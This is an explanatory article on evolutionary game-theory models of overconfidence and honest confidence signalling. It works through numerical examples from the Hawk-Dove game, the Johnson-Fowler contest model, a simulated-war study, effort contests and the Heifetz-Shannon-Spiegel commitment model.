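# Evolutionary models of strategic overconfidence and honest confidence signalling

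## What are overconfidence, calibration and honest confidence signalling?

Overconfidence means rating one's ability, rank or chance of being right higher than the facts warrant. It is one of the most common errors of human judgement, and researchers have offered it as an explanation for wars, strikes, lawsuits, business failures and stock market bubbles. Biologists, economists and psychologists have used mathematical models of competition to study how this error could spread and persist. In related theoretical work, researchers study when people will report their confidence honestly, given that exaggerating takes no effort.

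The persistence of overconfidence is puzzling because it leads to harmful mistakes. An animal that overrates its strength picks fights it will lose, and a trader who overrates his judgement loses money to better informed traders. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, describe the usual presumption that natural selection should have produced minds that form true beliefs, because true beliefs are better guides to action. Many false beliefs are consistent with this presumption. Delusions come from a breakdown of the mind's machinery, and many ordinary errors come from healthy minds working with poor information. A false belief that helps its holder is harder to explain. McKay and Dennett considered several candidates and accepted only "positive illusions", which are flattering views of one's own qualities, control and prospects. Such views might raise ambition and persistence,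 or make a bluff more credible. Without a model, it is hard to tell whether those gains could outweigh the harm from the errors in competition with rivals who see themselves accurately.

### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated speaker states claims with 70% confidence, 70% of them turn out to be right. The table gives invented figures for two speakers, each of whom makes 100 claims at each confidence level.

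| Stated confidence | True claims, calibrated speaker | True claims, overconfident speaker |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 55 |
| 80% | 80 | 66 |
| 95% | 95 | 75 |

The overconfident speaker's near-certain claims fail 25 times in 100, when a listener who took the stated confidence at face value would expect 5 failures. It takes many claims to detect this, because a single false claim made with 80% confidence is little evidence of overconfidence. A speaker can also be calibrated without knowing much. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

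### Three forms of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) showed that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is an inflated view of one's own performance, as when a student believes he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is an inflated view of one's rank. For example, a student may think she came top although half the class beat her. Overprecision is too much certainty that one's belief is accurate. People can give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, but ranges of this kind contain the right answer less than half the time. *Overconfidence in probability distributions* (Soll, Palley and colleagues) describes overprecision as putting too much probability around a favoured answer.

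These errors can move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better. Moore and Healy explain this reversal by imperfect information, without assuming that people are vain. People have imperfect information about their own performance and worse information about other people's, so they adjust both estimates towards what they expected beforehand, and adjust their estimate of others more.

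Suppose a student expects a score of 5 on a quiz, but the quiz is so easy that everyone scores 9. Her gut feeling is that she scored 9, but she only partly trusts it. If she moves three quarters of the way from 5 to 9 when estimating her own score, and half of the way when estimating the others' scores, she gives herself 8 and them 7. She has underestimated her score and overplaced her rank. On a hard quiz where everyone scores 1, the same arithmetic gives 2 for herself and 3 for the others, which is overestimation with underplacement. Her reasoning is sensible in both cases, so average overestimation on a hard task is weak evidence for a bias that evolution has to explain. Overprecision is more persistent, and Moore and Healy found no comparable reversal for it.

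Models of contests deal mainly with strength, so they involve overestimation and overplacement. Models of persuasion and advice deal with the chance that a particular claim is right. In these models, overestimation and overprecision coincide, because someone who is too sure that they answered a question correctly is making both errors.

### Belief and report

A confidence report is what a person tells others about how sure she is, which can differ from how sure she actually is. Suppose Ana is a builder who finishes 70% of her jobs on time and is bidding for another job of the same kind.

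| Ana's belief | Ana's report to the client | Description |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | Honest and accurate |
| 70% | 90% | Bluff: she reports more confidence than she has |
| 90% | 90% | Self-deception: she is sincere but wrong |
| 90% | 70% | Understatement: the figure is accurate, but she does not believe it |

A bluffing Ana and a self-deceived Ana both tell the client 90%, but the bluffer knows the true figure and can refuse a contract with a ruinous penalty for lateness, which the self-deceived Ana would sign. Self-deception may compensate for this by making her more persuasive. In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue that a sincere speaker gives off none of the cues of a conscious lie. A client who fines late builders could easily lead Ana to understate her confidence, so that she promises less while thinking as highly of herself as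 before.

Here, a report is honest if it matches the speaker's belief and calibrated if it matches the facts. Honest confidence signalling occurs when speakers' reports continue to match their beliefs even though they are free to exaggerate. It does not guarantee calibration, because a population of self-deceivers could honestly report inaccurate beliefs.

"Self-deception" has a stricter sense in philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* describes the traditional account, in which self-deceivers know the truth but persuade themselves of the opposite, and so seem to believe both at once. Evolutionary models rarely require this contradiction, and assume only that the individual holds an inflated belief.

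### Selection, stability and the Hawk-Dove game

Fitness is an individual's expected contribution of offspring to the next generation. Evolutionary game theory measures payoffs in fitness, much as economics measures them in money or satisfaction, and a strategy with above-average fitness becomes more common. Under a standard rule, a strategy's next share of the population is its current share multiplied by its fitness relative to the average, so a strategy with a 10% share and 1.2 times the average fitness has a 12% share in the next round.

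That rule does not require genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) notes that "evolution" here can mean cultural change in beliefs and norms, and the rule also applies when traders copy the methods of richer traders or when people repeat whatever worked last time. Genes do seem to have a real but modest influence on overconfidence. In *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, Tymula and colleagues (2025) estimated from 1,120 twins that genetic differences account for about 19% of the variation between people in overestimation and 17% in overplacement, and that most of the rest comes from circumstances particular to the individual. These figures cover only differences between people, so they cannot rule out an inherited tendency that everyone shares.

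Selection also requires a trait to last long enough to affect an individual's fortunes, and psychologists disagree about how stable overconfidence is. *Is overconfidence an individual difference?* (Li, Hale and Moore, 2025) found only mixed evidence that the same people are overconfident across tasks, occasions and measures. *Individual differences in overconfidence* (Lawson, Larrick and Soll, 2026) argues that a stable common core emerges when researchers analyse the measures together.

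A strategy is evolutionarily stable if rare alternatives cannot displace it once nearly everyone uses it. Formally, the established strategy must do better against itself than a newcomer does against it. If the two do equally well, the established strategy must instead do better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Without this second condition, a newcomer that does equally well could drift upwards in number until it took over.

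The standard illustration is the Hawk-Dove game. Two animals meet over a resource worth V. A Hawk attacks and keeps fighting until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A Dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Two Hawks are equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that lowers its payoff by C. Two Doves share the resource. With V = 4 and C = 10, the average payoffs are as follows.

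| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | (V − C)/2 = −3 | V = 4 |
| Dove earns | 0 | V/2 = 2 |

Neither an all-Hawk nor an all-Dove population is stable. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 4, while the Doves earn 2 from one another, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns 0, while the Hawks lose 3. The population is in equilibrium when the share of Hawks is V/C, here 40%. A Hawk then earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The result is the same if every animal plays Hawk 40% of the time. That mixed strategy passes the second step of the test because it does better against Hawks and Doves than they do against their own kind. It loses 1.2 on average against a Hawk, while Hawks lose 3 against each other, and it earns 2.8 against a Dove, while Doves earn 2 from each other. If V exceeds C, Hawks gain on average even against other Hawks, and the whole population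 becomes Hawks.

A population can be stable without being well off. In this example, everyone would earn 2 if all played Dove, but selection lowers this to 1.2. How much aggression survives depends on the benefit-to-cost ratio, which is the value of the resource relative to the cost of fighting. Many models of overconfidence depend on the same ratio. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) treats Hawks and Doves as the extremes of a confidence scale, where a Hawk has unlimited faith in its own strength and a Dove has none.

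Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that the main argument of the 1973 article in which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced evolutionary stability was about "retaliators", which fight dangerously only if the opponent does so first. They say it is therefore not strictly correct to trace the game to that article, as textbooks often do.

### Shared confidence, cheap talk and costly signals

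Hawks and Doves only fight or withdraw, but people also tell one another how sure they are, and groups benefit from this. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, observe that each brain has direct access only to signs of its own reliability, so people acting together must say how sure they are before the group can give more weight to the better informed. Imagine two walkers at a fork, with no reason beforehand to prefer either road. One is 80% sure of the left road and the other, on independent evidence, is 60% sure of the right. If both are calibrated and say so, they should go left, and will be correct about 73% of the time. But giving more weight to confident people also rewards anyone who exaggerates their confidence. If the second walker wants to lead and claims 90%, the pair will turn right and be correct only about 27% of the time.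 *Own and others' confidence in social information use* (2026) adds that people who project high confidence have the most to gain from listeners who are unsure of themselves.

The second walker's claim is cheap talk, a non-binding message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff. Cheap talk can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows why with the example of a job applicant, Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low. Her employer does not know and thinks the two equally likely. It wants to give her a demanding job if she is able and an undemanding one if she is not. Suppose an able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and nothing from the other, while a less able Sally gets nothing from the demanding job and 1 from the other. Neither type has a reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. If the demanding job instead pays so well that a less able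 Sally would also get 2 from it, both types claim high ability and the claim carries no information. The employer then makes the safer choice and gives Sally the undemanding job, which leaves an able Sally with nothing even though she told the truth.

Sally needs a costly signal, one that stays informative because sending it falsely costs more than it gains. Suppose a difficult course costs an able Sally 0.5 in effort and a less able Sally 1.5. Passing it wins the demanding job, which is worth 2 more than the alternative to the able Sally but only 1 more to the less able one, so only the able Sally enrols. If the course cost each of them 0.5, both would enrol, and passing it would not show which Sally was able. Similarly, a red deer stag's roar gives rivals reliable information about his size and strength because, as Leimar and McNamara explain, a weak animal would find the signal too costly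 or impossible to produce.

The penalty may also fall on liars alone. If the employer catches half of all false claims and a caught liar loses 3, the less able Sally expects to lose 1.5 by a lie that gains her 1, so the able Sally can prove her ability just by stating it. An honesty norm works the same way if people share an expectation that reports match beliefs and penalise those they catch exaggerating. A proper scoring rule similarly encourages honest numerical reports, because a person gets her best expected score by stating her true belief.

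## When does overrating one's own strength win contests?

The animals in the Hawk-Dove game are all equally strong, so none can overrate its own strength. Real animals, people and armies differ in strength, and before a fight they can usually judge roughly who is stronger. The political scientists Dominic Johnson and James Fowler included both features in a model published in *Nature* in 2011. In it, overconfidence spreads when the contested resource is valuable enough relative to the losses from fighting, and underconfidence spreads when the resource is worth too little.

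### The Johnson-Fowler model

Two individuals meet over a resource worth r. Each has a capability, a number representing fighting strength, and decides whether to claim the resource. If only one claims it, that individual takes it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c in the fight, and the stronger one wins the resource. If neither claims it, neither gets anything.

With perfect information, the stronger individual would claim the resource, the weaker would withdraw, and nobody would fight. Johnson and Fowler add two distortions. The first is an error in judging the rival. In the simplest version of the model, each individual is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the rival's capability by an amount e. The second is a bias in judging oneself. Each individual adds a fixed amount k when assessing its own capability, so it is overconfident if k is positive,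 unbiased if k is zero and underconfident if k is negative.

An individual claims the resource whenever it thinks it is stronger than its rival. Let a be its true advantage, its own capability minus the rival's, and let k be the amount by which it overrates itself. It then claims when a + k is greater than the amount by which it overestimates its rival. Suppose that errors about the rival have size e = 1 and that an unbiased individual (k = 0) is stronger by 0.5. If it underestimates its rival by 1, it believes it is ahead by 1.5 and claims. If it overestimates its rival by 1, it believes it is behind by 0.5 and gives up a resource it could have won.

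Its expected fitness from a meeting is

p_W(r − c) + p_L(−c) + p_O(r)

where p_W is the probability that it fights and wins, p_L is the probability that it fights and loses, and p_O is the probability that it claims unopposed. Biases that bring higher expected fitness become more common.

In this model, an individual's estimate of its rival depends on the rival's true capability and on chance, not on the rival's opinion of itself, so overconfidence cannot frighten anyone away. A stronger rival withdraws because of its own mistake, and the overconfident individual profits only because it had put in a claim. Models that add bluffing, such as the one in *The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016), drop this restriction.

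### A worked example

Suppose e = 1, r = 2 and c = 1, and the rival is unbiased. The player's true advantage is equally likely to be +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 or −1.5. The table compares an unbiased player with an overconfident one whose bias is k = 1.

| True advantage | Rival claims | Unbiased player claims | Unbiased player's average payoff | Overconfident player claims | Overconfident player's average payoff |
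|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.5 | never | always | 2 | always | 2 |
| +0.5 | half the time | half the time | 0.75 | always | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | half the time | half the time | 0.25 | half the time | 0.25 |
| −1.5 | always | never | 0 | half the time | −0.5 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | | 0.8125 |

The bias changes the player's behaviour in only two of the four cases. At +0.5, the player is slightly stronger. An unbiased player withdraws half the time, but the overconfident player always claims. Each extra claim wins the resource, and half of them lead to a fight, so an extra claim gains r − c/2 on average. The overconfident player makes this extra claim half the time, for an average gain of r/2 − c/4, or 0.75. At −1.5, the player is much weaker and the rival always claims. Half the time, the overconfident player enters a fight it cannot win, for an average loss of c/2, or 0.5.

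Overconfidence is therefore advantageous when the gain, r/2 − c/4, is greater than the loss, c/2. Adding c/4 to both sides gives r/2 > 3c/4, or r/c > 3/2. Here r/c is 2, so overconfidence is advantageous. If the resource were worth only 1.2, the gain would be 0.35 and the loss would still be 0.5.

The overconfident player earns more than an unbiased player, despite losing most of its fights. In 16 average meetings, an unbiased player takes the resource unopposed six times, wins one fight and loses one. The overconfident player takes it unopposed seven times, wins two fights and loses three. The extra win and the extra unopposed claim together add 3 to its payoff, while the two extra defeats subtract 2.

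These figures hold while most rivals are unbiased. The payoffs change as overconfidence spreads among rivals. The next table gives the player's average payoff against rivals with different biases.

| | Rival's bias 0 | Rival's bias 1 | Rival's bias 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's bias 0 | 0.75 | 0.4375 | 0.375 |
| Player's bias 1 | 0.8125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Player's bias 2 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

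Against unbiased rivals, a bias of 2 does even better than a bias of 1, because they leave so much unclaimed. But once most individuals have a bias of 1, a player with a bias of 1 earns 0.5, while an unbiased newcomer earns 0.4375 and a newcomer with a bias of 2 earns 0.375, so neither newcomer can spread.

The bias settles at 1 because that is the size of the error. An individual with k = e always claims when it is the stronger, since even its worst overestimate of the rival cannot cancel the bias, so it never gives up a resource it could have won. Any further bias only adds claims in meetings where it is the weaker and an equally overconfident rival is certain to claim as well. Everyone earns 0.5 when all have a bias of 1, compared with 0.75 when all are unbiased, because they fight more often over the same resources.

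### How the outcome depends on the stakes

Johnson and Fowler worked out which populations are stable at each benefit-to-cost ratio. With the two-valued error, their results are as follows.

| Benefit-to-cost ratio (r/c) | Stable populations |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident by e |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | Unbiased populations and mixtures of different biases are possible |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident, or very underconfident individuals live alongside unbiased ones |

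Underconfidence does better at low ratios because fights become the main danger. In an example with e = 1 and the same four advantages, the resource is worth 1 and a fight costs 4, so r/c is 1/4. Individuals with a bias of −1 never claim when they are weaker and claim half the time when they are stronger. Two of them never fight, and each earns 0.25 on average. An unbiased newcomer claims more often and gets more unopposed resources, but it sometimes claims when its advantage is −0.5 and has to fight a stronger rival. Those fights reduce its average to 0.1875, so it cannot spread.

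An error that takes only two values is artificial. Johnson and Fowler also let the error follow a normal distribution, in which small mistakes are common and large ones are rare. The broad middle range then disappears. Populations become overconfident when r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfident when it is below that, and an accurate view of oneself is stable only exactly at the threshold. Overconfidence can also evolve at less favourable stakes than in the two-valued version, even when the resource is worth less than one contestant's cost of fighting.

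More uncertainty about rivals leads to more bias. If e were zero, the stronger individual would always claim without overconfidence, and a positive bias would only make an individual start fights it loses. If e rises from 1 to 2, an individual can overestimate a rival's strength by 2 points, so it needs a bias of 2 to be sure of claiming whenever it could win. When fights are very harmful, an individual that might underestimate its rival by 2 needs to underrate itself by 2 to be sure of avoiding fights it would lose. Normally distributed errors have no maximum size, but a wider spread of errors still produces more overconfidence at high stakes and more underconfidence at low ones.

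The Hawk-Dove game is the special case in which every individual has either unlimited confidence or none, so perception plays no part in decisions. A Hawk wins half its fights against other Hawks, earning r/2 − c on average, and earns r against a Dove. A Dove always earns nothing. With r = 2 and c = 3, a Hawk loses 2 on average against another Hawk and gains 2 against a Dove, so the two types are in balance when half the population are Hawks. These payoffs differ slightly from the standard game's, in which two Doves share the resource and only the loser of a fight is injured.

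Johnson and Fowler extended the model to contests among three players and to fights that cost the winner less than the loser. In the worked example, such changes would alter the stakes that overconfidence needs. If winning a fight cost nothing, an extra claim at +0.5 would be worth the full r, and overconfidence would pay whenever r/c exceeded 1. If the player instead faced two unbiased rivals of equal strength, the chance that both would stay away at +0.5 would fall from a half to a quarter. More of the player's successful claims would then involve a fight, so overconfidence would pay only if r/c exceeded 1.75.

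Whether the model explains human overconfidence depends on the stakes our ancestors faced, which nobody has measured. *Overconfidence is universal?* points out that underconfidence is also an equilibrium of the model, and that Johnson and Fowler were speculating when they suggested that the benefit-to-cost ratio had been high enough over human history. The model shows that overconfidence could have evolved this way, but showing that it did would require independent evidence about the value of the contested resources and the cost of the fights.

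### The role of the decision rule

Individuals in the Johnson-Fowler model claim a resource if they think they are stronger, regardless of its value. *Evolution* (van Veelen and Nowak, 2011), a commentary in the same issue of *Nature* as the model, describes overconfidence as a short cut to the right decision for this reason. When the resource is valuable, it is worth risking an occasional losing fight to collect what others leave unclaimed. A perfectly rational individual would work this out from the odds and the payoffs, but one with a simple rule can behave in much the same way by overrating its strength.

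Overestimating the value of a resource can have a similar effect to overrating one's own strength. *Overestimating Resource Value and Its Effects on Fighting Decisions* describes a computer simulation in which animals considered their hunger and the value of a food item when deciding whether to fight. Selection favoured animals that overestimated the value of food, either when they were hungry or all the time, and never favoured underestimation. The set-up did not guarantee this result, because losers were penalised and two animals that both declined to fight could each still get food. The animals that overestimated food entered more contests, although they did not overrate their own strength.

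Gannon and Zhang (2020), in *An Evolutionary Justification for Overconfidence*, replaced the simple rule with full calculation. Their players are equally strong, so each has an even chance of winning a fight, but they hold different beliefs about that chance. In one version of the model, players can't see an opponent's confidence, and each chooses the action he believes has the higher expected payoff. Suppose the winner gets 2, the loser gets nothing, and a fight reduces each side's payoff by 1.5. In equilibrium, 80% of players fight. A player who fights meets another fighter 80% of the time, losing 0.5 on average, and takes the prize unopposed the other 20% of the time. His expected payoff is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 2 = 0, the same as if he withdrew.

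Overconfident players always fight in this equilibrium, and they can easily form the majority. If the cost of fighting is between half the value of winning and its full value, more than two thirds of players fight. But overconfident players earn no more than accurate ones, who know that fighting and withdrawing are equally good and can do either. Only players so underconfident that they never fight die out. In the Johnson-Fowler model, unbiased individuals fall behind partly because their rule prevents them from responding to the stakes. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues therefore argue in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* that biased beliefs must be distinguished from biased outcomes.

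Gannon and Zhang also found a case in which overconfident players disappear. If a fight harms a player more the further he misjudges his own ability, players who judge themselves accurately do better than everyone else. The same applies to a climber who overrates his skill and chooses a route too hard for him, because the danger comes from the rock and no rival's withdrawal can offset it.

### Overconfident states in a simulated world

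All these contests are single meetings between two individuals. Real competitors often have several rivals at once, and a victory can make them stronger for the next fight. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011), in *Fortune Favours the Bold*, studied these conditions with an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many actors follow fixed rules.

The simulated world is a grid of 900 provinces, divided among 50 states at the start. Each state judges its own strength by multiplying its true resources by a confidence factor, so a state with a factor of 2 thinks it is twice as strong as it is. The starting factors vary widely, but their median is 1, so the initial population is unbiased as a whole. States see their neighbours' true resources. Johnson and colleagues chose this rule because if rivals believed an overconfident state's view of itself, they would back down, and overconfidence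 would succeed automatically.

Each round of the simulation has five steps.

1. Every state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces.
2. It estimates its chance of defeating each neighbour and attacks the one it is most likely to beat, provided that it puts the chance above 50%.
3. It divides its resources among all the wars it is in, including those that its neighbours started.
4. Chance decides each war, with odds that favour the side that has committed more resources.
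5. The winner takes one neighbouring province from the loser. If a state loses its capital, or a province is cut off from the capital, the provinces affected become independent states with the same confidence factor as the old one.

Suppose a state has 100 units of resources and its only neighbour has 150. An unbiased state would stay at peace. A state that overestimates its own strength by a factor of 2 believes it has 200 units and attacks, although it will probably lose. Overconfident states fight every war that unbiased states would fight, plus wars against stronger opponents, so one would expect them to destroy themselves.

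In 200 runs of the simulation by Johnson and colleagues, the surviving states were typically overconfident. Each run stopped when one state remained or when 50 rounds had passed without a war, and most ended with a single state. In one run that they show in detail, the winning state overestimated its resources about fourfold. They then varied the size and shape of the grid, the number of states, how decisive superior resources were and the initial spread of confidence. In all 162 combinations of these settings, the median final confidence factor was above 1, ranging from 1.05 to 3.09 with a mean of 1.61. The most successful states were moderately overconfident, and those with extremely high factors did badly.

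Johnson and colleagues give three causes for this success. They call the first the lottery effect, because fighting more wars is like holding more lottery tickets. For example, a bold state might fight four wars with a 40% chance of winning each, while a cautious state fights one with a 60% chance. If each war moves one province, the bold state loses 0.8 provinces on average and the cautious state gains 0.2. But the bold state has a 2.6% chance of winning all four wars, so among 50 such states there is a 73% chance that at least one will gain four provinces, while no cautious state can gain more than one. In the simulation, early conquests also bring in more resources, which make later victories more likely. Van Veelen and Nowak make the same point with roulette. Gamblers who overrate their skill lose money on average, but the biggest winners will be among them because they play so often.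 Overconfidence can therefore spread this way when a few large winners take nearly everything, even if it ruins most of those who have it.

The second cause is accidental cooperation. States look for the weakest neighbour, so several of them often attack the same victim in the same round. The victim must split its resources, which raises each attacker's chance of winning. Overconfident states attack more often, so they benefit more from these unplanned alliances. The simulation has no defensive alliances, which Johnson and colleagues acknowledge could protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence. They argue that defensive alliances are harder to form, since each member would prefer to let the others fight.

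The third cause is the threshold for attacking. Suppose states attack only if they put their chance of winning above 70%. An unbiased state then passes up a war it has a 60% chance of winning, while an overconfident state may put its chance above 70% and attack. With this threshold, overconfidence does even better than in the main simulation. If the threshold is 30%, unbiased states start wars they will probably lose, and underconfident states do best because they stay out of them. As in the Johnson-Fowler model, the most successful bias depends on the decision rule.

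Whether overconfidence wins also depends on the losses from fighting. In the main simulation, the loser of a war gives up a province, but fighting itself uses up no resources. When Johnson and colleagues made both sides lose resources in proportion to the force their opponent committed, the final level of overconfidence fell as these losses rose, and overconfident states prevailed only while the losses were fairly low. They expect that overconfidence would survive greater losses if the attack threshold were higher, or if conquests were worth more to the winner than to the loser.

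Johnson and colleagues cite research finding that states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and a majority since 1945. This is what one would expect if states often overrate their chances, though a state might also start a war it expected to lose if peace looked worse. The record does not show that overconfidence was beneficial. Johnson and colleagues suggest that it may have been in earlier centuries, but doubt that it still is, given how expensive modern wars have become. The states in their simulation cannot learn from experience, and they look for a chance to attack in every round. Real leaders may also differ from simulated states because they can enjoy the spoils of a war while others suffer the losses.

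### Contests of effort

In the Johnson-Fowler model, strength is fixed when two rivals meet. In a race for promotion or a lawsuit, much depends on how hard each side tries, and overconfidence can change that. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025), in *Learning and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, studied a newcomer who is unsure of his ability and overestimates the chance that it is high. Overconfidence can lead him to work harder in both rounds of a two-round contest, which makes him more likely to win.

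Winning the first round can also make his self-image less accurate. Suppose that able newcomers are twice as likely as others to win the first round, and that this newcomer has a 10% chance of being able but believes it is 20%. After a win, the true chance is 18% and he believes it is 33%, so the gap has grown from 10 points to 15. If the true chance had been 80% and he had believed it was 90%, a win would have raised these figures to 89% and 95%, shrinking the gap to 6 points. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris find that, in general, early success increases overconfidence in newcomers who were unlikely to be able and reduces it in those who were likely to be able.

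Too much confidence has the opposite effect on effort. *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests* (2024), by the same economists, analyses two-player contests in which the result depends on ability, effort and luck. A player who overrates his ability thinks each hour of work achieves more than it does, which encourages him to work. But he also thinks he is ahead, and if he believes he has almost won, he sees little point in working harder.

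To see how these two effects combine, suppose two equally able players put in the same effort, which adds 1 point to each player's result, and the difference in their luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The table shows how fast one of them thinks his chance of winning would rise with further effort.

| Player's view of his own ability | Perceived gain in the chance of winning, per unit of extra effort |
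|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.40 |
| 1.5 times the true level | 0.53 |
| 2 times the true level | 0.48 |
| 3 times the true level | 0.16 |

The incentive to work harder is strongest for the player who overrates himself by half and weakest for the one who overrates himself threefold. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris prove that this pattern holds in the contest's equilibrium. When the two players have equal ability and equal costs of effort, a moderately confident player works harder than his rival and is more likely to win, while a player with very low or very high confidence works less and is more likely to lose. Moderate overconfidence also did best in the simulated wars, but for different reasons, since states there could not choose how hard to try. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's players also know more than those in the Johnson-Fowler model. Each knows that his opponent's view of himself is mistaken and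 chooses his own effort with that in mind.

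## Can a bias pay because rivals see it and respond to it?

In the Johnson-Fowler model, rivals cannot tell how confident an individual is, so its confidence does not affect what they do. If they can tell, they may change their behaviour in response. A firm that expects an optimistic competitor to overproduce may cut its own production, and the competitor then gains from an error that would otherwise have cost it money. Economists call such a bias a commitment, because it binds its holder to behaviour that rivals have to take into account.

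The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of his freedom of choice. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away, and the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The bet works only if the seller knows about it, and it prevents any sale if the seller has already bound himself to accept no less than $19,000.

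A state of mind can make a commitment credible, as a bet can. Schelling observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on a stranger's porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to be paid if his eyes are bloodshot. Others may likewise give way to an overconfident person if they can see that he will press ahead whatever they do, even though he did not set out to bind himself.

### The Heifetz-Shannon-Spiegel model

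Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, built an evolutionary model of this effect. Two individuals, i and j, meet and choose how much effort to make, x_i and x_j. The true payoff to i is

(A − b·x_j − x_i)x_i

where A is the basic return on effort and b, a number between −1 and 1, measures how much the other's effort matters. If b is positive, the other's effort lowers i's return, as when two boats fish the same lake. If b is negative, it raises i's return, as when two partners build up a business.

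Each individual perceives the basic return, A, as A + t, where t is positive for an optimist, zero for a realist and negative for a pessimist. The two individuals each choose the effort that looks best to them given what the other does, and selection then acts on their true payoffs. Optimists in this model overrate what their effort will earn. They do not compare their strength with a rival's, and the model includes no fight.

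With A = 10 and b = 0.5, two realists each choose an effort of 4 and earn (10 − 2 − 4) × 4 = 16. The table shows what happens when an optimist replaces one of them.

| Optimist's bias (t) | Optimist's effort | Realist's effort | Optimist's loss from excess effort | Optimist's gain from the realist's response | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.05 | 3.99 | 0.003 | 0.027 | 0.024 |
| 0.526 | 4.28 | 3.93 | 0.079 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
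| 1 | 4.53 | 3.87 | 0.284 | 0.302 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 5.07 | 3.73 | 1.138 | 0.676 | −0.462 |

The loss is the square of the excess effort, so an effort of 4.05 instead of the ideal 4 loses only 0.0025. The gain comes from the realist working less, and it grows roughly in proportion to the bias. The gain therefore exceeds the loss when the bias is small, but not when it is large.

A realist could not get the same benefit by announcing an effort of 4.28. If the other player believed him and cut back to 3.93, the realist's best choice would be 4.02, and the other player knows this. The optimist will choose 4.28 because he overrates the return and thinks it is his best response to 3.93.

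Heifetz and colleagues prove that the whole population converges on a single bias,

t = b²A/(4 + 2b − b²)

which is 2.5/4.75, or about 0.53, in this example. The result holds for any starting population that contains the full range of biases, provided that types with higher average payoffs grow faster. The proof works by elimination. Suppose biases initially range from −5 to 5. The most profitable bias is about 0.63 against a rival with a bias of −5, and about 0.45 against a rival with a bias of 5. Any bias above 0.63 does worse than 0.63 against every possible rival, and any bias below 0.45 does worse than 0.45, so all of these die out. Against the rivals that remain, the most profitable bias lies between 0.525 and 0.528, and further rounds of elimination leave only 0.526.

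The next table compares this case with one in which effort helps the other player.

| Average payoff | b = 0.5 | b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Realist among realists | 16.00 | 44.44 |
| Lone optimist among realists | 16.07 | 44.64 |
| Optimist among optimists | 15.51 | 46.28 |
| Lone realist among optimists | 15.44 | 46.08 |

When b = 0.5, efforts are strategic substitutes, so the more one player does, the less the other wants to do. The optimist's hard work makes the realist hold back, which benefits the optimist because the realist's effort harms him. When b = −0.5, efforts are strategic complements, so hard work by one player encourages the other. The optimist benefits again because the realist's effort now helps him. The formula's numerator contains b squared because one factor of b gives the other player's response and the second gives the effect of that response on the optimist. The selected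 bias is therefore positive in both cases, and is about 0.91 when b = −0.5.

With substitutes, a lone optimist gains at the realist's expense, but once everyone is an optimist, they all work too hard and earn less than a population of realists would. A realist still cannot return, because he would earn only 15.44, which is less than the optimists earn. With complements, everyone gains from optimism. Realists work too little because they ignore how their effort benefits others, and optimism partly corrects this.

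Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, had already found a case like the first one, but in financial markets. Two traders compete to profit from private information about an asset. If one of them trusts his information too much, he trades more aggressively, and his rival, who knows this, trades less. The overconfident trader can then earn more than his rational rival, and more than he would if he were rational. For some parameter values, two investment funds choosing managers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better with an overconfident manager whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both managers were rational. The traders' error is closer to overprecision than to an inflated view of their strength, and the owners of the funds need not share it.

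### What if rivals cannot see the bias?

All these gains depend on the rival's response. Heifetz and colleagues therefore also studied a population in which players see each other's type in only some meetings and otherwise know only how common each type is. With A = 10 and b = 0.5, as the share of meetings with visible types falls, the selected bias falls almost in proportion.

| Share of meetings in which types are visible | Selected bias |
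|---|---|
| 100% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 0% | 0 |

The same figures apply if types are always visible but some tasks are solitary. When an optimist spends half his time on work that involves no rival, his errors there hurt him and bring no benefit, so selection again reduces the bias to 0.26.

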